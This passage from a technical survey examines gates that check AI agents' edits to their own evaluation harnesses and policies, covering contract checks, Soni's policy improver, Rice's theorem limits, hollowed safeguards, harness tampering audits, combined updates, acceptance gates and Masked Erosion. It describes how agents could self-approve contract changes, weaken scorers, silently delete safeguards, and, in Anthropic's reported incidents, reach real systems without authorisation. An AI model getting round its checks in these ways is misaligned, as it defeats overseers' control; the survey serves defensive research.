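The example contract never lets the agent edit that file. NVIDIA likewise recommends that only the user be able to change an agent's configuration files, and only by hand. The drawback is that a person has to write every change to the contract, including changes that add protection. If the agent's task needs a new folder that the contract doesn't list, the work stays blocked until someone updates the contract.

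Another option is to let the agent tighten the contract but not loosen it. If the gate allows only edits that tighten the contract, no sequence of automatic edits can produce one that permits something the original prohibited.

The difficulty is recognising a tightening. Adding a line under `protected` looks like one, but it can have the opposite effect. Suppose the project has a file named `deploy.yaml` that the contract doesn't list, so the check refuses every change to it. The agent then adds this line:

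```
- {id: max-users, file: deploy.yaml, field: max_users, kind: number}
```

Because `deploy.yaml` now has a rule, the check no longer refuses it as unlisted, and the agent can change every other field in it as long as `max_users` doesn't rise. With this check, adding a rule is sure to tighten the contract only if the rule applies to files the contract already lists. A check that recognises these tightenings needs more code, which makes it harder to verify. It would also let accidental tightenings pass, as already happens with the limits. For example, accidentally removing `train.py` from the free list would stop all work on training until a person restored the line.

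The most flexible option is to let the agent propose any change to the contract but require a person's approval. This takes reviewers' time, and agents may have to wait. The gate also has to confirm that someone approved this exact version. GitHub can cancel an approval when the diff changes, and can require approval from someone other than the last person to push. But it can't prove that a person controls an account. Extra CODEOWNERS treats an approval as human if GitHub classifies the account as a user, but according to the tool's documentation, an automated account can have the same classification. An agent with access to a second account of this kind could approve its own change.

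For a small project whose contract changes a few times a year, forbidding agents to edit it is probably the best choice, because the rule adds little work and is easy to test. Automatic tightening makes more sense where agents often add files that need protection.

### Soni's *Falsifiable Release Gates*

Soni's agent runtime, Antahkarana, has a policy that determines which actions it allows, reports or blocks. A component that Soni calls the improver proposes changes to this policy, and the runtime processes each proposal as follows:

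1. The improver writes the proposal in a format that can express only changes to policy rules, such as a threshold or a blocked category.
2. The runtime calculates from the rules themselves whether the change tightens or loosens the policy. It ignores any label that the improver supplies.
3. A fixed series of tests tries the new policy on a collection of attacks and on recorded cases. If the measured effect differs from the predicted one, the runtime closes the proposal.
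4. A tightening that passes can take effect immediately. A loosening always waits for a person to merge it.

The first step is the main difference from the example gate, which has to refuse contract edits that the agent is able to write. Soni's improver can't express an edit to the tests or to the program that judges its proposals, because the format has no terms for them. A team could do something similar by having agents request contract changes through a form that offers only changes known to tighten the contract. The restriction also rules out useful proposals, such as a correction to a faulty test.

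Soni demonstrates the process with one adopted change. The runtime gives each action a risk score, and after some near misses, the improver proposed lowering the notification threshold from 0.80 to 0.59. The change passed the tests and took effect automatically. The test on recorded cases may also prevent some excessive tightening, since an earlier version accepted a new threshold only if it caught more problems without raising more false alarms.

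The paper's strongest evidence concerns the control component that authorises actions. Soni wrote a simplified model of it, and a program checked all 291 states the model can reach. In every state, three properties held: no action took place without a matching token, no action followed a supervisor's order to stop, and no token worked twice. Soni then made three deliberately broken versions of the model, each violating one of these properties. The program caught all three violations and found the shortest sequence leading to each, which took 4, 8 and 5 steps. The broken models are part of the permanent test suite, so the suite would fail if the program stopped detecting these violations.

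A correct model is of little use if the software behaves differently. Soni therefore replays records of the runtime's actions through the model, and CI fails if the model rejects one. The model accepted a million artificial records of permitted behaviour and rejected a record that Soni had constructed to bypass the control component.

Soni then added features over six further releases, and the test suite grew from 122 tests to 563. Soni reports that the original safety rules held without change. One of these releases lets the system improve its own performance as well as its policy. In a run with a small language model, accuracy on held-out questions rose from 20% to 70%. The gate rejected one candidate that only made the model more confident and another that made it less accurate.

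The results have important limits, most of which Soni acknowledges. Soni, the paper's only author, designed the runtime, its rules and its tests. An outside attack challenge and a long trial in production were still incomplete when he wrote the paper. The exhaustive checks cover small models, with at most 291 states, and exclude the learned component that assigns the risk scores. Soni also checked that the rules survived each release, but this doesn't prove they will survive the next one.

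The 291-state result also provides little evidence about policy changes. One of the paper's tables lists it beside six rules, including the ban on automatic loosening, but the detailed account covers only the three properties about actions. The evidence that the improver can't loosen the policy comes from the format's design, a test in which misleading evidence led to no forbidden proposal, and the tests of Soni's threshold-tuning component.

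### When the contract data is false

Even a gate that meets all of Anderson's conditions gives wrong verdicts if someone has altered the contract it reads. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts*, study this problem in a different kind of gate, which hides dangerous tools from an agent unless the agent needs them for its task and is authorised to use them. In this gate, each contract describes one tool, including what it does, how risky it is and what authorisation it needs. The gate has no other source for these facts, so a false description can make it reveal a tool it should hide.

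Iyer and Babu's defence, ContractGuard, compares each tool's description with a signed reference copy and restores any important field that differs. When a tool runs, ContractGuard also discards any result the description didn't declare, so the gate can't rely on it. Iyer and Babu tested this mainly in a simulation with 100 tools, trying every combination of alterations that their model of an attacker allowed. None succeeded against the complete system. Two of the attacks also failed in tests with six commercially hosted language models acting as the agent. The exhaustive search had exposed a gap in an earlier version, which let an attacker remove a tool's authorisation requirement while keeping a trusted signature.

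Iyer and Babu acknowledge that ContractGuard gives no protection if an attacker can replace the reference copy. In the example project, the reference copy is the contract in the base commit, so its integrity depends on who can write to the main branch and who can edit the repository's rules. Signing the contract or protecting the branch doesn't ensure that the contract is correct. If a developer had listed `limits.yaml` as a free file by mistake, the gate would let an agent raise the limit.

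## What a check on the text of a change cannot see

A change can weaken the evaluation without altering any protected file, even if the contract is correct and the agent can't interfere with the gate. The check compares only text, and whether a safeguard works depends on what happens when the code runs.

### Why some verdicts have to be wrong

No check can avoid this problem completely. The argument has four steps:

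1. A safety property, such as "the scorer counts every harmful answer", is a statement about what the code does.
2. Two pieces of code can look different and do the same thing, or look almost the same and do different things. To decide whether an edit preserves the property, a check therefore has to answer a question about behaviour.
3. By Rice's theorem, no program can answer every question of this kind correctly.
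4. A check that returns ALLOW or REFUSE for every possible edit must therefore get some of them wrong. It either blocks edits that preserve the property or passes edits that break it.

The example project shows why the third step holds. For any program P, an agent could add a few lines to `score.py` that make the scorer first run P for up to n steps, where n is the number of characters in the answer. If P finishes within n steps, the scorer counts the answer as harmless. Otherwise, it scores the answer as before.

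If P finishes after k steps, the new scorer misses every harmful answer of k characters or more. If P never finishes, the new scorer behaves exactly like the old one. A check that was always right about this kind of edit could therefore determine whether any given P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that. Running the new scorer on sample answers can miss the weakness too, because P might finish only after more steps than the longest sample has characters.

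The theorem rules out a perfect automatic check, but it doesn't establish how often a check will be wrong. A good check might be right about every edit a team sees in a year. A check can also return PERSON when it can't decide, as the example check does for new test prompts, which avoids some errors but takes reviewers' time. Since no automatic check is perfect, a team has to choose which errors it prefers. A team using the example contract accepts false blocks on `score.py`, where the contract blocks even a harmless tidy-up, and false passes on `train.py`, where it allows everything.

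*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) describes this trade-off exactly for gates that rely on a fallible judge. Its gates check an agent's actions, such as payments and emails, but the reasoning also applies to diffs. If a gate may miss a share β of violations, the lowest rate of false blocks that any rule using the same information can achieve is roc(β). Combining judges or wrapping them in more software can't beat that rate unless it brings in new information. A cleverer rule about the same diff can therefore improve a contract gate only up to this limit. To improve it further, the team needs other evidence, such as the results of running the code.

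Limiting missed violations can mean blocking most harmless instructions. Ray had 23 language models judge 132 short instructions, 35 of which had harmful goals. When Ray set the threshold to keep missed violations below 10%, one of the better judges missed only 1% but blocked 78% of the harmless instructions. At a target of 5%, every judge had to block everything, because each threshold was based on about 17 harmful examples, too few to certify a 5% miss rate even if the judge missed none.

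Ray's formula also assumes that blocking an action doesn't affect what the agent proposes next. In a paired test on 389 tasks, one gate stopped 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but five others succeeded only when the gate was on. A contract gate that sends refusals back to the agent could also change what the agent proposes next, so a team can't predict the gate's error rate just by running it on old diffs.

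### Restricting edits until a program can decide

Rice's theorem applies to programs in general, but a project doesn't have to let an agent write arbitrary programs. In `limits.yaml`, the agent can change the harm limit only by changing a number, so comparing the old and new numbers always shows whether the change weakens the limit. The team could go further by freezing `train.py` and moving ten training settings, each with a permitted range, to a separate file. People would still have to establish that the frozen code is safe for every permitted setting, but they could do this once instead of for every change.

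This approach is well established in program synthesis, where a computer searches for a program that meets a specification. Chen, Bian and colleagues note in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) that one branch of the field uses a grammar to limit the candidate programs, which keeps the search within what a computer can decide. The proposal format in Soni's runtime, which can express only changes to policy rules, has a similar purpose.

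Ray also establishes that a gate can stop every violation of a policy before it happens, without interfering with compliant behaviour, only if each violation occurs at a definite step that the gate can recognise from the history so far. A daily cap on payments to one recipient meets this condition. A rule that every payment must eventually have a confirmation doesn't, because at any point the confirmation could still come.

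In the example project, a gate can enforce "the harm limit never rises" but not "anyone who suspends a test must eventually restore it", because no single merge breaks the second rule. The team could replace that rule with a stricter one that has a deadline, such as refusing the fourth merge after the suspension unless it restores the test.

The guarantee also depends on the facts the gate receives, because Ray's theorem assumes correct answers to questions such as whether an email contains personal data. If a model supplies those answers, the gate will act on any that are wrong.

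Even a language for writing rules can become too powerful to analyse. Ray shows that if rules can use two counters that can rise, fall and be tested for zero, no program can always determine whether a set of rules will ever block anything. In a more limited language, where counters can only rise and can only be compared with fixed numbers, a program can always find the answer, though it may take a long time. That language can still express spending caps, a login before access, and a ban on messages after a user withdraws permission. The example contract is simpler than this, but a team that keeps adding conditions to its contract language could make it impossible to analyse.

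The main objection to restricting edits is that it also restricts improvement. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) states the conflict as two conditions on a gate that judges an endless series of changes. Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts the nth change if it is unsafe, and TPRₙ the probability that it accepts the nth change if it is beneficial. The conditions are

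Σ δₙ < ∞ and Σ TPRₙ = ∞.

The first condition leaves some chance that the gate never accepts an unsafe change, and the second ensures that improvements continue. A gate with a constant false-pass rate above zero fails the first condition, however low the rate. At 0.5%, for example, the chance of at least one false pass is about 78% after 300 independent unsafe proposals. Restricting the agent to ten settings could reduce δₙ to zero, but the gate would then block every improvement that needs new code.

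No project runs forever, so a team may reasonably accept a small risk over the next few hundred changes. But most teams use coding agents to write code, so they have to leave at least one file, such as `train.py`, free for the agents to edit. A text check won't be able to judge some of the changes to that file.

### Free code that feeds the scorer

Suppose `score.py` gets the model's answers by calling a function in `train.py`. To save memory, an agent changes the function to return only the first 100 words of each answer. In 17 of the current model's 31 harmful answers, the harmful part comes after those words. The scorer now counts only 14 harmful answers and reports a rate of 1.4%, so the model passes.

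The contract check allows the change because `train.py` is a free file. The prompts, scoring code and limit all have the same hashes as before. But the function was part of the rule, because it affected which models passed.

The team can fix this by moving the function to a protected file and having a separate job load the trained model and collect its answers. But the team can't protect everything that affects the scorer's input, because that input includes the model's answers and the agent's task is to change the model. For instance, training on the test prompts could raise the score without changing a protected file.

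The audit of harness tampering by Wang and colleagues shows that an edit's location and wording may reveal little about whether it is harmful. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the audit's planted pairs of harmful and harmless edits, which yielded 1,765 samples for judging a given edit and 1,801 for finding the harmful ones.

Both edits in a pair were in the same place, so a rule based only on location would treat them the same and be wrong about one. The wording helped very little, as a simple text classifier trained on similar examples was right 56.2% of the time, compared with 49.6% for random guessing. The best language models did much better, but they read the surrounding code and reasoned about its effect.

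The table shows how often GPT-5.6 Luna reported tampering in the published runs of each of the five systems they audited, and which part of the process was prominent among its findings.

| System | Iterations with a finding | Total findings | Prominent role |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 145 | Running a version (42%) |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 425 | Evaluation (59%) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 166 | Recording (30%) |
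| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 17 | Running a version (41%) |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 21 | Evaluation (38%) |

If these unverified counts are roughly right, a contract that protected only the scoring code would miss much of the problem, especially in ADAS and ScientistOne. The exact share is unknown because the labels describe what the edited code does, not which file it is in.

The final best agents in HyperAgents had 5.2 findings on average, even more than those in the Darwin Gödel Machine. In both systems, some findings from the first ten iterations were still present after 80 to 100.

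### Safeguards that remain in the text but stop working

A contract can require certain code to stay in a file that agents may otherwise edit. Suppose the contract requires `train.py` to call `remove_harmful`, which filters harmful examples out of the training data. An agent reorganises the file so that the function still runs, but the next line trains on the original, unfiltered data. The check finds the required call and allows the change.

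*Bounded Loops* (2026) uses the term "hollowing" for work that keeps its structure but loses its content, and so passes a gate that checks only structure. The paper reports 14 instances in its own project. Yao and colleagues describe a similar case from a coding benchmark, where a solution's output was short enough to pass a test that only compared lengths but was no longer a valid compressed file.

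Safeguards can also disappear through a series of ordinary improvements. Chen and colleagues studied this with 24 small Python and Java programs for tasks such as database access, login and file handling. In each series, a language model revised a program ten times, following one of four kinds of request: add features, improve performance, strengthen security, or make a vaguely described improvement. With GPT-4o, 43.7% of the 96 series ended with more vulnerabilities than they started with. Even when the requests were to strengthen security, the figure was 28.6%.

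A common defence is static analysis, in which a program scans code for known patterns of vulnerability. In three cases that the researchers confirmed by hand, it missed the loss of a safeguard:

- When asked to simplify some code, the model deleted a function that validated users' input.
- When asked to improve performance, it replaced specific error handling with code that silently ignored errors.
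- When asked for an administrator shortcut, it added a route that skipped the permission check.

Chen and colleagues compared defences by using GPT-5-Nano to revise the programs and Claude Opus 4.5 to review the results. The reviewer looked for security defects that the scanner might miss, and its findings did not affect what the gates blocked. The table shows the share of series that ended with more problems than they started with.

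| Gate | More serious vulnerabilities, by scanner | More security defects, by reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| Scanner | 0% | 20.8% |
| Tests | 10.4% | 22.9% |
| Tests and scanner | 0% | 12.5% |
| SCAFFOLD-CEGIS | 0% | 2.1% |

The scanner gate looks perfect by its own measure because it rejects whatever the scanner reports. Chen and colleagues suggest that it also made the hidden defects worse, because a model that passes the scan may attempt larger rewrites. The evidence for this is weak. The percentages are consistent with 96 series per gate, so the increase from 12.5% to 20.8% would be from 12 series to 20, which is small enough to be chance. The total amount of code changed was also almost the same with and without the scanner. The safer conclusion is that the scanner didn't prevent this kind of loss.

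Before each revision, SCAFFOLD-CEGIS records security-related parts of the program, called semantic anchors, such as functions whose names begin with `validate_`, code that raises a permission error, or a rule that every database query must use parameters. A revision passes only if the tests succeed, the scanner reports no new problems, the change isn't too large and the important anchors remain. The system also gives the model lessons from rejected revisions. It completed 77% of tasks, compared with 100% when no gate could reject a revision.

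The 2.1% figure depends on one model's reviews of small, single-file programs. Many of the anchors are also text checks that look for a phrase or a function's name and inputs. They would catch a change that deletes `remove_harmful` but could miss one that keeps the call and ignores its result.

A stronger check, called a "semantic floor", tests that an edited safety gate still behaves like a reference version, not just that the gate is still present. *Masked Erosion* (2026) describes semantic floors, which are the subject of Kumar, Talreja and Jha's *Gate Presence Is Not a Safety Invariant* (2026). In the example, the team could feed 300 known harmful examples to the old and new versions of `train.py` and compare what reaches the training step. Testing `remove_harmful` alone wouldn't be enough, because that function still works.

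If none of the 300 examples got through, the team could be 95% confident that the new version lets through less than about 1% of similar examples. This is little evidence about other kinds of harmful data, and an agent that knows the examples could write code that handles only those. When the safeguard is an instruction to a language model, the comparison also holds only for the model tested, since a deletion that makes no difference with that model may matter with another.

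### Changes that are harmful only together

One agent edits `train.py` to copy the test prompts to `data/check/`, so developers can read them beside sample answers. Another agent later edits `train.py` to load every file under `data/` instead of a fixed list. Either change would be harmless on its own, but together they make the next run train on the test prompts, so the model's score no longer shows how it handles new questions.

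Both diffs change only a free file, so the check allows them. The copied prompts don't appear in either diff because the program creates them when it runs. A person who reviewed the changes on different days could easily miss the connection too.

In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for such combinations in agents that update their own memory, prompts, skills and tools. In their simplest illustration, one update adds Bob to a group that may use the listed bank accounts, and another adds an account to the list. Bob can then use the new account, which neither update alone would have allowed.

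For each pair of updates, the researchers ran the original agent, the agent with each update alone, and the agent with both. They kept only pairs for which the first three versions were safe and each update preserved the agent's performance on the task. They counted a failure only if the agent's actions gave evidence that the combination had caused it, which makes it less likely that they counted random lapses.

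| Benchmark | Eligible pairs | Unsafe together | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 157 | 22 | 14.0% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 | 18.2% |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 | 1.5% |

The researchers found 43 failures in total. They also found 18 cases, among 716 eligible groups of three updates, in which each update and each pair was safe but all three together were not. The rates depend heavily on how the researchers paired updates with tasks, and all the agents used one model, Qwen3-32B. The results show that such failures occur without an attacker, but not how often they would occur in a typical project.

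Checking every combination quickly becomes impractical. If an agent has n items in each of three components, there are 3n² pairs of items from different components and n³ triples with one item from each. With 20 items in each component, that makes 9,200 combinations, and one more item adds 440.

Testing the whole updated agent takes less work but is less reliable. One such method still let 12 of the 43 failures through, because a test run reveals a bad combination only if it uses all the relevant parts. Zhang and colleagues instead keep a map of likely interactions and check a combination when the agent is about to use it. Their method let three failures through and checked 20% to 34% of actions. It is a runtime control, so it complements a contract gate but doesn't help the gate judge a diff.

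### Faults outside the repository

Some faults never appear in a diff. Suppose a file in the example project states that evaluations run without internet access, but the company hosting them has misconfigured its network so that they can reach the internet. The contract check has nothing to reject because the file hasn't changed.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) discloses real cases of this kind, in which Claude models reached the internet during tests involving third-party environments and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Tarre's *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed misconfigured environments. The models' instructions said the exercise was a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic found the incidents in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed.

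A check on Anthropic's own code would probably have missed incorrect settings in another company's system. To detect them, a team has to test the environment itself, for example by trying to make an outside connection before each evaluation and calling off the evaluation if the connection succeeds. But this test covers only the connections the team tries.

### Which changes a text check catches

The table applies the example contract to the main kinds of change, with the added requirement that `train.py` call `remove_harmful`.

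| Change | Does the text check catch it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Someone raises the harm limit | Yes | The check compares the old and new numbers |
| Someone edits, renames or deletes the scoring code | Yes, but it also blocks good corrections | Any edit changes the hash, whatever its effect |
| Someone adds easy test prompts | Partly | The check sees new prompts but can't judge their difficulty, so it refers them to a person |
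| Someone deletes the call to `remove_harmful` | Yes | The required text is missing |
| The call stays, but training ignores its result | No | The required text is still there |
| Free code shortens the answers that the scorer receives | No | No protected file changes |
| Two harmless changes to free code combine to leak test prompts | No | Each diff follows the contract, and the leak happens only when the code runs |
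| A hosting company leaves internet access on | No | The project has no diff to check |

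## Gates that decide by test results

A test run can often reveal problems that a text check misses. An *acceptance gate* keeps a change if its measured results on a set of tasks are good enough. It usually runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and keeps the better one. For example, the contract check allowed an edit to `train.py` that still called `remove_harmful` but ignored its result. An acceptance gate would train a model with each version of `train.py` and give both models the test prompts. The model trained with the edited version would probably give more harmful answers.

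Deciding by test results takes far more compute than comparing two files, because every proposal in the example project needs a training run. Two runs of the same code can also produce slightly different models, and adding test prompts doesn't remove that variation. Most of the experiments described below avoid these training runs by changing only the harness around a fixed model.

### Scores that a change can inflate

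An acceptance gate also depends on an accurate score. It would accept the earlier edit that shortened the answers before scoring, because that edit lowered the reported rate of harmful answers. A contract therefore needs to protect the gate's tasks and scoring code.

Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *CoHARL*, which trains a coding agent's model by reinforcement learning while a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.7, rewrites the harness. Hidden tests decide whether the agent has solved a programming problem. A harness that showed the agent those tests could raise its score without making it a better programmer, so the team turned off access to the tests in the starting harness and added an audit that rejects attempts to restore it. In a separate search that left the model unchanged, the audit rejected all six proposals because they would have restored access, and the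 search produced no new harness.

These six refusals came from a check on the proposed code, and a gate based only on scores might well have favoured the same proposals. In the main training run, the team inspected the five harnesses the system had admitted and found no access to hidden tests. The team acknowledges that this doesn't rule out other information leaks, and that six refusals don't show how often such attempts succeed.

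CoHARL adds each accepted harness to a pool of up to eight instead of replacing the current one. The model trains with several of them, and their results determine how often the system uses each one later. To limit the effect of lucky early results, the ranking subtracts c/√n from each harness's score, where c is a constant and n is the number of times the system has used that harness. The final agent solved 27.6% of 110 test problems, compared with 21.2% for harness search alone and 20.3% for model training alone. Each result comes from a single training run, and none isolates the effect of the audit.

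### Improvements that are only luck

The simplest acceptance rule, called *greedy*, keeps the new version if it solves more tasks than the old one. Because an agent's results vary from run to run, a change that does nothing can pass. According to *Masked Erosion*, a greedy gate with 40 tasks would accept such a change about 40% of the time.

A system that improves itself may make this decision hundreds of times. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares such a system to a researcher who tests many hypotheses on one dataset and keeps whatever looks significant. The paper's gate compares the two versions task by task and ignores tasks that both solve or both fail. It starts with a value of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 whenever only the new version solves a task, and halves it whenever only the old version does. The gate accepts the change if the value reaches 20.

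If the new version is no better, the expected value never rises above 1. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the actual value has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often the gate checks the results. Eight wins in a row are enough to pass, but a single loss raises the requirement to ten wins.

ZayxShawn tested this with small language models that revised their own prompts. When no real improvement was available, the greedy rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them brought no gain on 120 fresh questions. The stricter gate accepted almost none. But when a known fault left room for a gain of about 18 percentage points, the stricter gate achieved only 14. The guarantee covers each proposal separately, so 100 useless proposals could still lead to about five false acceptances.

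*SAGE* (2026) describes a similar gate, which also compares results task by task because a total score hides which tasks an edit fixes and which it breaks. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) gives a validation rule that guarantees, with high probability, that an adopted change improves expected results on users' tasks. These methods help identify real gains on the measured tasks, but those tasks may not cover everything the team cares about.

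### Regimes and the limits of small gains

A change can also do well because its author fitted it to the test tasks. Nakajima (2026), in *Regimes*, describes a system that guards against this with held-out questions, which it doesn't use when writing a change. The system improves an agent that answers questions about long chat histories, in five steps:

1. It runs the agent on 50 questions and identifies the most common kind of failure that it can repair.
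2. A language model writes a repair, such as an addition to the agent's prompt.
3. The repair must pass checks on its code and run without errors in a sandbox.
4. It must reduce that kind of failure on the same 50 questions without lowering overall accuracy.
5. The system tests the agent with and without the repair on 100 held-out questions, and adopts the repair if accuracy doesn't fall.

The system can't change the part that classifies failures, because it could then improve its results by redefining them.

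Nakajima repeated the process with five different selections of questions. Of the 44 repairs the language model wrote, one failed the initial checks, 27 failed on the 50 questions, two failed on the held-out questions and 14 passed. Accuracy on the held-out questions rose by 5 to 10 percentage points in four of the five selections. The held-out test rejected few repairs, but it still matters because in an earlier run, a gain of 18 points on the questions used to write the repairs shrank to 4 on held-out ones.

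In the fifth selection, the system adopted six repairs that each met the rule, but accuracy rose only from 78% to 79%, after reaching 85% at an intermediate stage. Five of the repairs changed the prompt, and their measured effects were +1, +7, +9, 0 and +1 points.

Nakajima gives two reasons why the individual results don't add up. Accuracy varies by roughly 2 to 4 points between runs, so a repair can appear harmless when it isn't. The later repairs mostly affected questions that earlier ones had already addressed. The gate is designed to prevent a loss at each step, but it doesn't guarantee that a long series of accepted changes leaves the agent better off. It also reuses the same 100 questions for every decision in a run, which makes the result more likely to be affected by chance.

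The paper proposes requiring a gain of about 2 points and stopping when further repairs no longer bring clear gains. Nakajima hasn't tested either rule. A 2-point threshold is at the bottom of the estimated range of random variation, so some repairs that scored higher only by chance would probably still pass.

A gate that allows no visible loss can still miss a gradual one. *HarnessX* (2026) describes a gate that rejects any edit after which the agent fails a task it could previously solve. The agent gets two attempts at each task. On one benchmark, five similar edits passed while hidden interactions built up between them, and a sixth then caused a 14% drop. The paper calls this a structural limitation of judging each edit separately.

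### Masked deletions and margin

A gate can also miss the removal of a safeguard when another safeguard prevents the same harm. Suppose a later version of `train.py` removes harmful training data with two filters, either of which is enough to keep the model under the 2% limit. If an agent deletes one, the rate of harmful answers hardly changes. The model may even become more useful, because it now trains on harmless examples that the deleted filter had removed by mistake. But if the remaining filter fails, nothing else removes the harmful data.

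*Masked Erosion* studies this problem in agents that rewrite their own harness. Let T be the set of safeguards in a harness, and h(T) the share of runs that end in harm on tasks designed to tempt the agent to cause it. The harness is *protected* if h(T) is at most 5%. A deletion from T is *masked* if the harness is protected before and after it, and *exposing* if the harness is protected only before it.

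The *margin* of a protected harness is the smallest number of safeguards whose removal leaves it unprotected:

m(T) = min { |T \ T′| : T′ ⊆ T and h(T′) > 0.05 }.

Here T′ is any set of safeguards that could remain, and |T \ T′| is the number removed. A margin of 2 means the harness can lose any one safeguard and stay protected, but removing some pair would leave it unprotected.

The first of the paper's two test environments is AppWorld, a simulation in which an agent uses apps on a person's behalf. The agent has notes containing login details, and in the harmful tasks the relevant note contains another user's working password. The starting harness has four safeguards:

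- AUTH labels every note with its owner's name.
- VERIFY allows a noted password only if it matches the user's own.
- PROFILE makes the agent check the account after logging in.
- CAUTION tells the agent to use only the user's own login details.

With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the main model in the study, the agent misused passwords in 69% of harmful tasks without safeguards and in none with all four. Either AUTH or VERIFY alone kept the rate below 1%, while CAUTION alone left it at 17%. Removing both AUTH and VERIFY was enough to expose the harness, so its margin was 2.

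Masked deletions rarely showed up in the test results. When the harness stayed protected, only 1.6% of harmful tasks showed the new version causing harm that the old one had avoided, compared with 42.2% when the harness was unprotected. A typical batch in the study had 40 tasks, about four of them harmful, so the chance that a batch shows any such harm is 1 − 0.984⁴, or about 6%. The gate's decision therefore depends almost entirely on whether the deletion helps the agent complete tasks.

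### How more testing can remove more safeguards

*Masked Erosion* gives approximate formulas for how often a gate accepts a deletion:

z = g√n/σ

P(greedy gate accepts) ≈ Φ(z)

P(paired gate accepts) ≈ Φ(z − 1.645)

The symbols have these meanings:

- g is the average gain in task success from the deletion, so 0.10 means ten more tasks solved per 100.
- n is the number of tasks in the batch.
- σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two versions on one task. The difference is 1 if only the new version solves the task, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise.
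- z is the expected gain measured in units of its random variation.
- Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

The *paired* gate accepts a change only if it passes a significance test at the 5% level. It counts the tasks that only one version solves, then calculates the probability of a result at least this good for the new version if each version were equally likely to be the one that solves each of these tasks. If the new version alone solves eight tasks and the old version alone solves two, the probability is 5.5%, so the gate rejects a change that a greedy gate would accept.

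Suppose that after a deletion, the new version solves 18% of tasks that the old version fails, and the old version solves 8% that the new version fails. Then g = 0.18 − 0.08 = 0.10. The two versions have different results on 26% of the tasks, so σ = √(0.26 − 0.10²) = 0.5.

The formulas then give these chances of accepting the deletion:

| Tasks in the batch | z | Greedy gate | Paired gate |
|---|---|---|---|
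| 20 | 0.89 | 81% | 23% |
| 40 | 1.26 | 90% | 35% |
| 120 | 2.19 | 99% | 71% |

Tripling the batch from 40 to 120 tasks doubles the chance that the paired gate accepts the deletion. The test is working correctly, because the new version does solve more tasks. But neither gate measures harm, so larger batches make it easier to delete safeguards that reduce performance. An agent can also propose the same deletion repeatedly. If each attempt has a 35% chance of acceptance, at least one of five independent attempts succeeds about 89% of the time.

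If a deletion has no effect on task success, z is 0. The paired gate then accepts it at most 5% of the time, while the greedy gate accepts it up to half the time, depending on how often the versions tie. The paper calls this case *drift*, because acceptance depends on chance, and calls it *selection* when a deletion brings a real gain. A significance test protects well against drift but poorly against selection.

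### The experiments

The researchers ran 411 improvement loops under ten gate rules. In 393 of them, the researchers planted a proposal to delete one randomly chosen safeguard at each step, and the gate accepted or rejected it. In the other 18, a language model rewrote the harness freely. Most loops had eight steps and used 40 tasks per decision. The planted deletions show how gates respond to attempts to delete safeguards, but not how often real systems would make such attempts.

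In AppWorld, the safeguards had little measurable effect on task success, so their deletion was drift. Five of the six greedy loops ended unprotected, four of them with no safeguards left, while all six paired loops stayed protected. The greedy gate's apparent gains were mostly luck, since its final harnesses solved 35.8% of ordinary tasks, compared with 40.0% for the starting harness.

The paired gate achieved this by rejecting nearly everything. It would accept a real improvement of 7.5 percentage points only 8% of the time, compared with 96% for the greedy gate. The researchers project that, if the acceptance rates stay the same, the chance that a paired loop is unprotected rises from 19% after 64 steps to 77% after 200.

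The second environment, OpsSim, simulates an operations service in which the agent must delete outdated entries without touching any still in use. Its most important safeguard, CONFIRM, requires the agent to ask an entry's owner before deleting it. When the agent had only three steps per task, it solved 30% of ordinary tasks with all four safeguards and 100% with none. Deleting safeguards therefore produced a large, real gain in tasks solved, and 7 of 12 paired loops ended unprotected.

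The researchers then gave the agent four steps and controlled the burden of using CONFIRM by having some owners never reply. The table shows how many of six paired loops ended unprotected.

| Task success lost to CONFIRM | 20 tasks | 40 tasks | 120 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | Not run | 0 | 5 |
| 8 points | Not run | 1 | 5 |
| 15 points | 0 | 6 | Not run |

With a 15-point penalty, all six harnesses survived with batches of 20 tasks, but none did with batches of 40. The results for 120 tasks are weaker evidence because the researchers drew the tasks, with repeats, from a pool of only 60 ordinary and 60 harmful ones. Counting each task once would have reversed four of the ten accepted deletions.

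The researchers recorded their predictions before running the tests. Of 177 predictions, 113 held, 49 failed, nine held in part and six couldn't be scored. Only seven of the 14 predictions behind the main claims held, although none of the failures reversed a claim. The researchers explained the AppWorld results as drift after their earlier prediction of selection there had failed. The effect of batch size has stronger support, because they predicted it and it follows from ordinary statistics.

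### Switching to a weaker model

A harness with a reduced margin can remain safe until something else changes. The researchers reran the final AppWorld harnesses that were still protected with DeepSeek's model, this time using Qwen3-30B, a weaker model. Harnesses from the paired loops led to password misuse in 0.4% of runs, compared with 30% for harnesses from the greedy loops and from three other gates that lacked a significance test.

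For DeepSeek's model, AUTH and VERIFY were interchangeable, but Qwen3-30B depended mainly on AUTH. Across all the final harnesses, Qwen3-30B misused passwords in 89 of 200 runs without AUTH and in 2 of 200 with AUTH and at least one other safeguard. A gate that tested only DeepSeek's model could not detect this difference.

The gap was much smaller with stronger models, at 2.5 percentage points for two GPT models. Qwen3-30B also solved only about 5% of ordinary AppWorld tasks, so few teams would choose it for this work. Strong models sometimes behave safely without being told to. In a separate retail simulation, DeepSeek's model asked for confirmation before all 136 record changes, even after the researchers removed the instruction to do so.

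### GEPA keeps the rules but changes the behaviour

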